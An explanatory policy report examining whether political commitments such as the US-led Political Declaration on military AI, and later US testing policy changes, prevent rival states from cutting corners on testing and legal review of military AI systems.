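# International commitments on testing military AI, and whether they stop rivals from cutting corners

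## How rivalry can lower testing standards, and what a pledge might change

Since 2023 governments have publicly promised to test military artificial intelligence (AI) properly, to review whether they can use it lawfully, and to keep people in control of it. The United States launched a Political Declaration in 2023 that other states can endorse. A summit series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) produced documents in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, and US and Chinese leaders made statements of their own in 2024 and 2026. These are all political commitments, which create no legal duty. A state that joins a treaty is legally bound to the other parties to follow its terms, and they can hold it legally responsible for a breach.

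These promises stem partly from a worry about competition. A military that expects its rival to field AI first may shorten its own testing, and the rival may reason the same way. Judging whether a promise could help requires knowing what the testing involves and why a hurried government would want to skip it.

### Testing one system from start to finish

One example of military AI is a system that picks out vehicles in video from a small drone. Soldiers now search such video by eye, and the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes efforts to give them software that speeds up the search.

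Testing starts from a defined use. "Finds vehicles" is too vague, but "marks trucks and armoured vehicles for a human operator, by day, over open farmland, from this model of drone" is specific enough for testers to know which conditions count and what a mistake is.

Developers train an image-recognition system by showing it many labelled images, of trucks for example, and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. It may therefore score well on those images and badly on others. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers therefore keep an independent set of data that developers never see, including examples from conditions missing from the training images.

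A single accuracy figure does not show how many objects a system misses and how many it wrongly marks. Suppose a test video contains 100 trucks and the system marks 90 objects, 72 of which are trucks. It has found 72 percent of the trucks (its recall), and 80 percent of its marks are right (its precision). A missed truck may lead to an ambush, while a false mark may lead somebody to fire on a tractor. When the Pentagon's Project Maven first tried its drone-video algorithm in combat, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which does not specify what kinds of mistakes made up the rest. Maven's use has grown a great deal since then. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to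 *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that pace, one error in a hundred would mean ten wrong targets a day, unless a person caught them.

In an operational trial, the soldiers who will use the system try it on the real drone in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense wants testers to check whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it goes wrong and react in time. Testers also attack the system, for example by corrupting its data or altering the camera's input.

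An official then decides whether to approve the system. The official needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that give justified confidence in the system for its defined use. The phrase "justified confidence" comes from *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework built on claims about a system, intended to get good systems into the field quickly as well as to catch critical risks. Careful testing does not always conflict with speed. For autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action, US policy adds two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The vehicle finder would not need these reviews if it only draws boxes on a screen, but it would if it were connected to a drone that attacks whatever is in the box.

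A system may need retesting after sign-off, because new software, a new camera or a new theatre of war can invalidate earlier results. The Department of Defense therefore tells programme managers to set criteria in advance for retesting fielded systems. Specialists call the whole set of checks TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. But the 2024 manual leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) and systems that learn by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature.

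### The lawyers' part

A separate legal review determines whether the state can use the system lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) argues that surveillance software is a means of warfare if it collects and processes information for targeting, even where a human makes the final decision. On this reading, the vehicle finder would need a review, but a program that only maps terrain would not.

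A legal review can approve a weapon with conditions that commanders must observe. Buchan imagines a robotic vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed in good weather but much less reliably at high speed in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it with such conditions, but the lawyer would need test results showing where performance falls off in order to write them. Even good results may mislead if no one can explain them, and in Buchan's view compliance may then be a matter of luck. A material change to the system calls for a new review. Some states and scholars want review to continue throughout a system's life, which Buchan thinks goes further than Article 36 requires.

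Whether a state is legally bound to review its weapons is a poor guide to whether it does. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, yet Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. The United States never joined and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, but it reviews its weapons anyway as a matter of policy. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the vehicle finder might go unreviewed if it were not an integral part of one. States mostly keep their reviews secret, so the true number could be higher, and outsiders can seldom tell a serious review from a formality.

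### Why learned systems are slow to test

Aircraft testers can measure performance at a number of speeds and altitudes and estimate the rest, because performance mostly changes smoothly and physical theory predicts where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why this approach fails for many learned systems. A tiny change in the input can flip the output. Failures can also be scattered through ordinary conditions instead of concentrated at the extremes, and no theory predicts where. The vehicle finder might recognise a truck on tarmac and on mud, then miss it when a wet tarpaulin catches the light at a certain angle.

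Good average performance is little evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case. Testers have to search for bad failures, using each result to choose the next trial, which takes longer than working through a fixed list. They may also be unable to repeat a failure they find, because they cannot recreate the exact image that caused it.

Realistic data are also scarce. A system trained on summer footage from one country may encounter snow, smoke or a different army's trucks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the realism and availability of data among the standing problems, along with the unknown performance of opaque AI components in untested scenarios.

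CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how drones that recognise targets in Ukraine need continuous updates from the battlefield because opponents keep refining their camouflage and evasion. A barely tested update may therefore work better than a well-tested version from a month ago. This means fast updating isn't always corner-cutting, since a responsible military at war would do some of it even if it weren't racing anyone. But every update also puts earlier test results in doubt, so testing has no natural end point and there is always a respectable argument for doing less of it.

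### How two careful states can both cut corners

Suppose two rival states are each developing a system for finding vehicles, and each system needs a year of testing. Both governments would rather both test fully than both rush, because rushed systems can kill the wrong people, and a mistaken strike could start a fight that neither wanted.

However, neither state can see inside the other's test programme. The first state's planners ask what happens if they test for the full year while the rival fields its system after three months. For nine months, the rival would find their vehicles faster than they could find its own. They weigh that against the risk that fielding early causes an accident, which may never happen. If they fear the delay more, they cut the programme to four months. The rival's planners make the same calculation, with better grounds for fearing delay now that the first state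 has cut its testing. Both states end up with unreliable systems and no lead over the other.

A state cuts corners when it fields a system with less testing or review than it would demand if it had no rival. When two or more rivals do this in response to what they expect of one another, the result is a mutual lowering of standards. This can happen even if no state is reckless or has already cut corners, because it is enough for each to expect the other to do so.

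Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, gave an early account of this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He denied that an arms race was under way, since AI research took up only about 0.7 percent of the US defence budget, but argued that the perception of a race could still produce a "race to the bottom" on safety. The strength of this pressure will vary, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how much it depends on the trade-off between safety and performance and on which state is ahead. These questions require formal models.

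Armies have a reason to test even when they face rivals, because they want weapons that work, and a vehicle finder that marks tractors as targets wastes missiles. Scharre accepts that this helps keep standards up but doubts that it is enough, because nobody knows a new technology's accident rate in advance and institutions under pressure tend to judge the risk to be as low as they would like. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft. The programme was behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

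The V-22 is good evidence that testing gives way under pressure, but that pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Militaries skip tests for many reasons, so an outsider who finds a thin test record cannot assume rivalry is the cause. Sometimes, though, officials make the link themselves. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, describes military AI as a race, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to clear away, and wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of public release.

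On a harsher reading, talk of a race is enough to lower testing standards. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to win acceptance for weaker safety thresholds in military AI. If so, reassuring the rival would solve only part of the problem, because some of those pressing for speed at home would still gain from it.

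### What a promise might change

A political commitment cannot force either state to finish its year of testing, but it might still help in four ways.

A pledge can state a shared standard. Two governments may each sincerely believe that they test well, even if one sets aside independent data for testing and retests after every major update and the other does neither. The pledge would expose this difference if it specified what counts as enough testing, rather than using a phrase like "appropriate testing".

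A pledge can reassure a rival. States lower their testing standards because they expect their rivals to do the same, so a state that convinces its rival it will take the full year to test removes some of the rival's reason to rush. Words alone may not convince the rival, and Scharre suggests that the state also be voluntarily open about its test procedures and send a costly signal by spending on test facilities. Even then, reassurance can only work on a rival that would test properly if it felt safe doing so.

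A promise can also strengthen the testers inside each government. They have to argue with programme managers for time and money, and may win more often if they can cite a commitment their own ministers made. This would work even if the rival ignored the promise. There is slight evidence of it in the United States, where the Department of Defense listed the Political Declaration in a table of key policy documents in its 2025 guidebook for testers. The listing does not show whether any system was tested for longer.

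Finally, a government that breaks a public promise may damage its reputation with allies, its legislature or companies whose technology it wants. But somebody has to notice the breach, and outsiders cannot tell a badly tested vehicle finder from a good one until it fails.

Two doubts apply to all four routes. The first is that a government that means to rush can sign as easily as one that means to test, so a rival learns very little from the signature. The second is that a pledge slows only scrupulous governments. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Scharre quotes, expected Russia and China to field less rigorously tested systems than the United States, and he concedes that nothing guarantees their good faith. He answers that rigorous testing produces weapons that work, so a careful state gives up less than it seems to. That argument is persuasive over ten years, but it will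 persuade fewer people in the middle of a war.

The two doubts do not sit easily together. If a promise changes nothing, it cannot handicap the state that signed it honestly. The second doubt has force only where the promise bites on one side and not on the other, and whether that happens is a matter of fact, to settle one commitment at a time. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What does it require? A state can break a promise to retest after every major update. It can hardly break a promise to test "appropriately".
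2. Who is bound, even if only politically? A pledge among allies may raise their standards, but it does little to calm a rival who stayed out.
3. What would show compliance? Published procedures, test budgets and records of delayed systems are all candidates, though governments keep much of this secret.
4. Did conduct change? The comparison is with what the state was already doing, and with what it would probably have done anyway.

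## The US-led Political Declaration on military AI

On 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the US State Department published twelve practices for the military use of AI and invited other governments to endorse them. The summit itself produced a broader call to action. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues report in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) that American officials wanted to describe irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail".

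The declaration's practices grew out of the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 ethical principles, and they resemble principles that NATO has adopted, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account in the American Journal of International Law. The United States was therefore promising to do roughly what its own policy already required, and any change in conduct would have to come mainly from other states. When the journal published its account on 30 October 2023, eight months after the declaration's launch, the State Department had not announced any endorsing states.

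Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 countries had endorsed the declaration. American diplomats had rewritten the text in the meantime, and they reissued it that November as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, with ten measures lettered A to J.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

The first version of the declaration attracted little support, and the United States revised it to bring in more states, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The revision removed two of the twelve practices.

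The February text said states should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons, but the November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many governments were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would make the weapons seem legitimate. The removal barely changed American policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains similar language and the United States has made the same commitment jointly with Britain and France. But no other endorsing state made the commitment. Depp considers its loss far more important than any other change in the negotiations, and he urged Washington to seek the same commitment among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

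The negotiators also moved the promise to keep talking from the list to a set of follow-up promises at the end, though Depp writes that they abandoned it. They did abandon a line on exports, under which the talks would have covered how to apply the practices to military AI that states sell abroad.

The other ten practices remained, most with changed wording. The trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems printed the February list almost word for word in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, so readers can compare the two versions.

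| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with law | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" AI with high-consequence applications | "All" is gone; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" them | Military organisations "adopt and implement" them |
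| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase removed |
| Development records | "Auditable" | Transparent to and auditable by the state's "relevant defense personnel" |
| Self-learning systems | A monitoring process for each | "Processes such as monitoring" |
| Shutting systems down | Designers build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Disengaging or deactivating is an example of a safeguard |

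Most of the edits in the table give governments more room to decide what they owe, although Depp regards all but the nuclear one as improvements or very minor. In the February text, every self-learning system needed a monitoring process and every system needed an off switch, but the November text lists both only as examples of what a state might do. Some of the edits are improvements, as Depp says. States now promise transparency as well as auditability, and the measure on training now covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

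The main sentence on testing did not change. Perhaps the new endorsers all agreed with it, or saw that it would require little of them.

### What the measures on review and design require

Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks (2023) explain the Declaration's wording measure by measure in a commentary with the same title. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army's top lawyer, did not. They stress that "military AI capabilities" include not only weapons but also intelligence analysis, recruitment, promotion and payroll. The same wording therefore has to suit both a payroll program and an armed drone, which the drafters managed largely by using the word "appropriate".

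Under measure B, states should take appropriate steps to ensure that they use military AI consistently with their legal obligations. A legal review is one such step, and Steene and Jenks also name training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. A state could therefore field the vehicle-finding software from the previous section without a legal review and cite its soldiers' training instead. The measure also does not specify when a review should happen, whether an update requires a new one, or whether anyone outside the ministry should learn the result.

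This gap matters because most of the Declaration's endorsers had no known practice of reviewing weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. Those that are parties to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons under Article 36, a duty that measure B does not change.

Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks take this to mean more than general supervision of a ministry. They model it on the two senior reviews that US policy requires for most autonomous weapons. A state would be in breach if no senior official ever looked at such a weapon. However, each state decides which applications are high-consequence, so a ministry could classify the vehicle finder as a mere aid to observation. The measure also does not extend beyond deployment. Steene and Jenks consider how commanders then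 use a system under the measures on law, care and training.

Measure F may be the most demanding of the group. Under it, states should ensure that their own defence staff can understand and audit a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. If a company refused to disclose where its training images came from, an army could hardly buy the vehicle finder and keep this commitment. But the measure requires only that an audit be possible, not that a state carry one out. Steene and Jenks are explicit that nobody outside a state's defence establishment needs to be able to audit anything, so the measure gives allies, legislators and rivals no right to see the records.

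Measure H commits states to "explicit, well-defined uses" for their systems. Steene and Jenks argue that the more vaguely a use is defined, the more likely a system is to do something nobody intended. Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that defining a use "sounds very basic" but is easy to get wrong. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), she gave the example of lawyers who were fined after ChatGPT invented court cases for their briefs. Governments have not agreed how narrow a use must be. One army might limit a system to trucks on open farmland in daylight, while another might consider "support to intelligence staff" well defined, even though it would give testers almost nothing to test against.

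Under Measure J, states should have appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks would match the safeguard to the seriousness of the possible failure. Their example is the automated self-destruct system on a space rocket, which reacts much faster than people could. A state that used an armed drone with no safeguards would breach the measure. But the off switch is only an example, so a state might still comply if nobody could recall its drone after launch, provided it had limited the drone's range or flying time.

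### Measure I applied to one drone system

Under measure I, states should ensure that their military AI undergoes "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for safety, security and effectiveness. The testing should cover each system's well-defined uses and continue throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning or updating in the field, states should ensure that its critical safety features have not degraded.

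Suppose an endorsing state buys the vehicle finder for daytime use over open farmland, and its testers need a year to complete a full test programme.

Some actions would break the promise on almost any reading. The army might field the system without trials, relying on the manufacturer's claims. It might test the drones only by day over farmland, then send them over a town at night. Or it might install new software every month but test only the first version, even though the promise covers the system's whole life cycle. If the software retrained itself on each day's footage, the army would also have to check it for new errors, such as marking ambulances as targets.

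Some weak testing practices would be consistent with the Declaration, or at least nobody could show otherwise. The Declaration sets no minimum level of performance, so a state may accept a system that finds 72 percent of the trucks it is meant to detect, or 40 percent. The manufacturer can run the tests itself, on images much like its training images, because states have not promised to use an independent tester or a separate set of data. The ministry does not have to report bad results to anybody.

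The Declaration does not clearly require a system to pass its tests. "Assurance" suggests that the evidence should justify confidence, but the Declaration does not define the word. A state could test a system rigorously, get poor results, field it anyway and still claim to have kept its promise. Other states would have good grounds to object, but they would first have to learn the results.

If fear of a rival leads the ministry to cut testing to four months, whether it breaches measure I depends on whether that testing was "appropriate and rigorous". Steene and Jenks advise more rigorous testing where a failure would do more harm, so an armed drone needs more testing than a payroll program, but this advice does not specify how much more. Officials could sincerely argue that delay would also lead to deaths and that four months was appropriate in the circumstances. The fear of a rival, which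 a testing pledge is supposed to counter, would then support the claim that the state had kept its pledge.

The drafters could have made the wording firmer by borrowing the Pentagon's own rules on independent test data and retesting. A government has either followed such rules or it hasn't, though outsiders would struggle to tell which.

### Who endorsed it and who stayed out

Most of the endorsing states joined within weeks. The number rose from 32 on 1 November to 47 later that month, according to Vergun's Defense Department news story, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, put the figure at 51, including the United States, in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*. The latest official count is 58 at the end of December 2024, which Palayer and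 Bruun take from the State Department. More than half of the endorsers were European when Depp wrote in March 2024, but Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic had also joined.

China did not endorse the Declaration, although some secondary reports say it did. In a November release, the U.S. State Department (2023) listed 45 endorsing states besides the United States, and China is not among them. The South China Morning Post called China "notably absent" at the time. The mistake probably comes from the summit in The Hague, where China joined a separate call to action. China generally prefers to handle military AI through the United Nations.

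Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the official list. In March 2024, Depp noted that Pakistan, the Philippines and Norway, a NATO ally, were absent too. He expected the United States to want to base autonomous systems in the Philippines.

These absences matter because the Declaration might otherwise help reassure rivals. The United States has endorsed it and China has not, while India and Pakistan were both outside it. American planners who worry about Chinese testing therefore have no Chinese commitment under the Declaration to rely on, and although Chinese planners have an American commitment, they cannot see the test records behind it.

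### Follow-up promises and the Maryland meeting

The ten measures set out what states "should" do, and a closing list sets out what endorsing states "will" do. They will implement the measures, release "appropriate information" about how they are doing so, make their commitment public, continue their discussions, and refine the measures or add new ones.

The promise to release information could be the most useful one to outsiders. A state that has published nothing since endorsing the declaration would find that hard to defend. But a vague paragraph on a ministry website might satisfy the promise, because the endorsing states set no deadline or common format for the reports and assigned nobody to collect them.

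The talks began on 19 and 20 March 2024, when 161 representatives of 60 countries met at the University of Maryland or joined online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, published by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting. By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, one of them during the meeting. Breaking Defense counted 46 endorsing governments in attendance, including the United States, and 14 observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting principles like the Declaration's into practice. Delegates repeatedly raised the problem of unintended bias, since a system trained on skewed data might mistake civilians for fighters. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials that anyone can use.

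The states then divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

- The United States and Bahrain took "assurance", which covers well-defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
- Canada and Portugal took "accountability", meaning care by personnel, auditable documentation and training (E, F and G).
- Austria took "oversight", with legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B, C and D).

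Measure A, on adopting the principles in the first place, applies to all of this work.

The assurance group had the task most relevant to corner-cutting. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said after the meeting that governments now had to get from principles to "benchmarks, test, evaluation, metrics" that could demonstrate they were following those principles. If the group had agreed on even a short list of minimum tests for a system like the vehicle finder, a state that cut its programme to four months could have been held to that list. Palayer and Bruun say the groups' work included developing technical standards, but they report no finished standard.

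In October 2024, the endorsing states were still presenting their exchanges and training at a United Nations side event (UN Web TV, 2024). They had planned another full meeting for 2025, but if it took place, there is little public record of it. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz, now out of government, and Kahn refer to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration. They suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of it, since the United States is stepping back from leading such efforts.

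### The case for the Declaration and the case against

American officials never presented the Declaration as a way to slow the adoption of military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who announced it in The Hague, spoke of "responsible speed", by which she meant adopting AI for its benefits while behaving safely and lawfully. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said after the Maryland meeting that it was "not just a piece of paper", because it was meant to build states' ability to meet the standards they had accepted. This is a reasonable aim for governments with no policy of their own, which can borrow tools and experience that the Pentagon took more than a decade to acquire. Depp adds a practical benefit for allies, who may refuse to let their forces work alongside autonomous systems they consider unsafe.

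Officials also saw a competitive use for the Declaration. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that almost 60 nations had endorsed it and said that shared values "set us apart from our strategic competitors", according to a U.S. Department of War news story. If the Declaration is partly meant to distinguish the United States and its friends from China and Russia, the absence of those two countries does it little harm, but it is also unlikely to reassure them.

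Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons criticised the Declaration most harshly. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for over a decade, in a forum that works by consensus. Most of them favour binding rules, but the United States opposes them. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts to negotiate a treaty. Critics worry that governments will treat a voluntary text as a substitute for law.

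Later events give only limited support to this fear, because some governments that endorsed the Declaration still wanted a further agreement on autonomous weapons. Austria, which had proposed treaty negotiations years earlier, endorsed the Declaration, led a working group and went on sponsoring UN resolutions on these weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate a new instrument on them, though not necessarily a binding one. France, Germany and Finland, all endorsers of the Declaration, were among them, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The Declaration also covers systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons probably would not, such as one that finds vehicles but leaves the decision to fire to a human. The campaigners have a stronger case about the United States, which preferred voluntary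 guidelines to a treaty before it wrote the Declaration and still did afterwards.

On the day of the launch, the Arms Control Association welcomed the American initiative as a positive signal but judged it too weak for the risks, in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). Steene and Jenks do not really dispute this, calling the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step", with regular meetings to follow. That was a fair answer in November 2023, but it depended on later steps, and there is little public sign of any after 2024.

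A 2025 UN report on military AI, summarised by Bruun and her co-authors, recorded a different complaint, that initiatives outside the United Nations may split the discussion and undercut forums where every state has a seat. Stewart had already given the American answer that different forums do different jobs, and that governments can discuss their practical difficulties more usefully among themselves. Officials probably do admit more about failed tests in private, but this privacy also keeps absent states from learning how the participants test.

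Depp supports the Declaration, but his own objection is the one most relevant to rivalry. He writes that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior" and merely records an existing norm. He credits American diplomats with reaching well beyond US treaty allies, and wanted them to focus next on undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Only four more states had endorsed the Declaration by the end of that year.

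## What the United States and the United Kingdom did after endorsing the Declaration

US rules already covered most of the Declaration's commitments, so better American testing after 2023 would be little evidence that the Declaration had an effect. A retreat would be more informative. If the government loosened its rules while remaining an endorser, and the commitment neither restrained it nor led to any consequences, then the commitment is weak. The Trump administration has loosened the rules considerably since May 2025. It is harder to show that soldiers now receive less thoroughly tested AI, and harder still to show that fear of a rival is the reason.

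### The rules the Pentagon already had

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department reissued it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department launched the Declaration. One of the ethical principles it repeats closely resembles measure I. Under that principle, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.

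If the army put the vehicle finder on an armed drone, the weapon would need testing. It would also need senior review if the drone selected its own targets, but not if an operator chose each truck, because the weapon would then count as semi-autonomous.

The testing rules apply however a service buys the weapon. Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is working to defeat it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After the first operational trials, they must test later changes to check that critical safety features still work, a requirement that measure I repeats almost word for word. The directive's standard is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than eliminate all risk, while the weapon still does its job.

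Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon's design. They check whether it will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, whether the plan accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, a similar group of three checks that the tests have measured performance under realistic conditions and that the legal review is complete. If a service then changes the algorithms or the intended targets so much that the earlier approval no longer applies, the weapon goes through both reviews again.

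Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. A system that shoots down drones approaching a base, for example, does not need it if an operator supervises and the system attacks only objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. A weapon with a waiver would still need tests, but no senior official would have to confirm that anyone had done them.

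Outsiders could not check any of this even in 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

### Cuts to the independent test office

The directive gives a large role to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress requires the Pentagon to have. The office is independent of the services that buy weapons. For autonomous weapons, it oversees the standards for realistic trials, judges whether systems under its oversight have met them, and approves the test plans of the largest programmes.

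On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop every function that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilian posts. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant work for slowing the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

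Sources differ on the size of the earlier staff. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts just before the order. Defense News gives 126 authorised posts, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 82 civilians actually working there. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilians. It was back up to 45 posts by January 2026. One of the closed units had handled emerging technologies, among other things, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

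The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. GAO's published figures do not break down the drop by reason.

Limited oversight of fast-track purchases may matter more for AI. The services can get equipment sooner through the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the test office received $10.6 million specifically to monitor more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Staff warned GAO that the services could use fast routes to avoid legally required trials. The count of 15 is for a single date, so it does not show how many programmes the office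 would have covered with its old staff.

In a November 2025 speech about buying weapons, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By acquisition risk he presumably meant the chance that a new system disappoints, and by operational risk the danger to troops who go without it. The two are hard to separate. For example, if the army buys the vehicle finder too early and it misses trucks, the soldiers who rely on it bear the acquisition risk.

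### Speed as policy in 2026

The department's AI strategy of January 2026, which lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, set the goal of an "AI-first" force. In the same month, Hegseth told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That requirement is hard to reconcile with measure H, under which every system should have a well-defined use. The two are compatible only if each programme still defines how it will use the model and tests it for that use.

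President Trump went further on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained that earlier administrations had slowed AI with "undue bureaucracy", told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and rescinded the previous memorandum on the subject. The new memorandum still requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for them. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Officials are to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so rivals and allies may never see them.

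Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order requires only that the update respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, so the Pentagon could tighten or loosen the testing rules.

A revision of the directive could exempt more weapons from senior review by changing its definitions, even if it kept every test. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while the update was pending, illustrates how. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids senior review, if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The directive does not settle whether a swarm of drones sent after such a formation may hunt for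 the tanks one by one if they scatter before the drones arrive. If the Pentagon decided that the drones may, a class of weapons that arguably choose their own targets would need no senior review.

The article also describes weapons that can already carry out a whole attack alone but that militaries operate with a person making the final decision. Anduril's Altius drones are one example, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Such a weapon stays in the lighter category partly because of how militaries choose to use it, and a commander under pressure could want to change that use. The 2023 directive forbids commanders to make that change without specific approval.

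### Congress pulls the other way

Lawmakers have been adding requirements while the Pentagon removes them. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the legal research group LawAI. Many speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and a committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI.

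In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the next year's act. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. A defense secretary could then no longer change the process without Congress. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would bar the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a subject that American negotiators had dropped from the Declaration in 2023 to win more endorsements.

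A Republican-led committee produced the draft after accepting mostly Democratic wording, and the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. So support for firmer testing rules does not come only from people who want fewer of these weapons. The practical difficulty is that the committee wants the operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against a clever enemy, in the same year that the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

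### Whether testing itself fell

All of this concerns rules, priorities and the people who oversee testing. The services run many of the trials themselves, so they can test as thoroughly as before with fewer overseers, at least for a while. The Pentagon does not publish the data that would help show whether testing of AI weapons fell, such as the number of trials per system or the months from first prototype to fielding, before and after May 2025.

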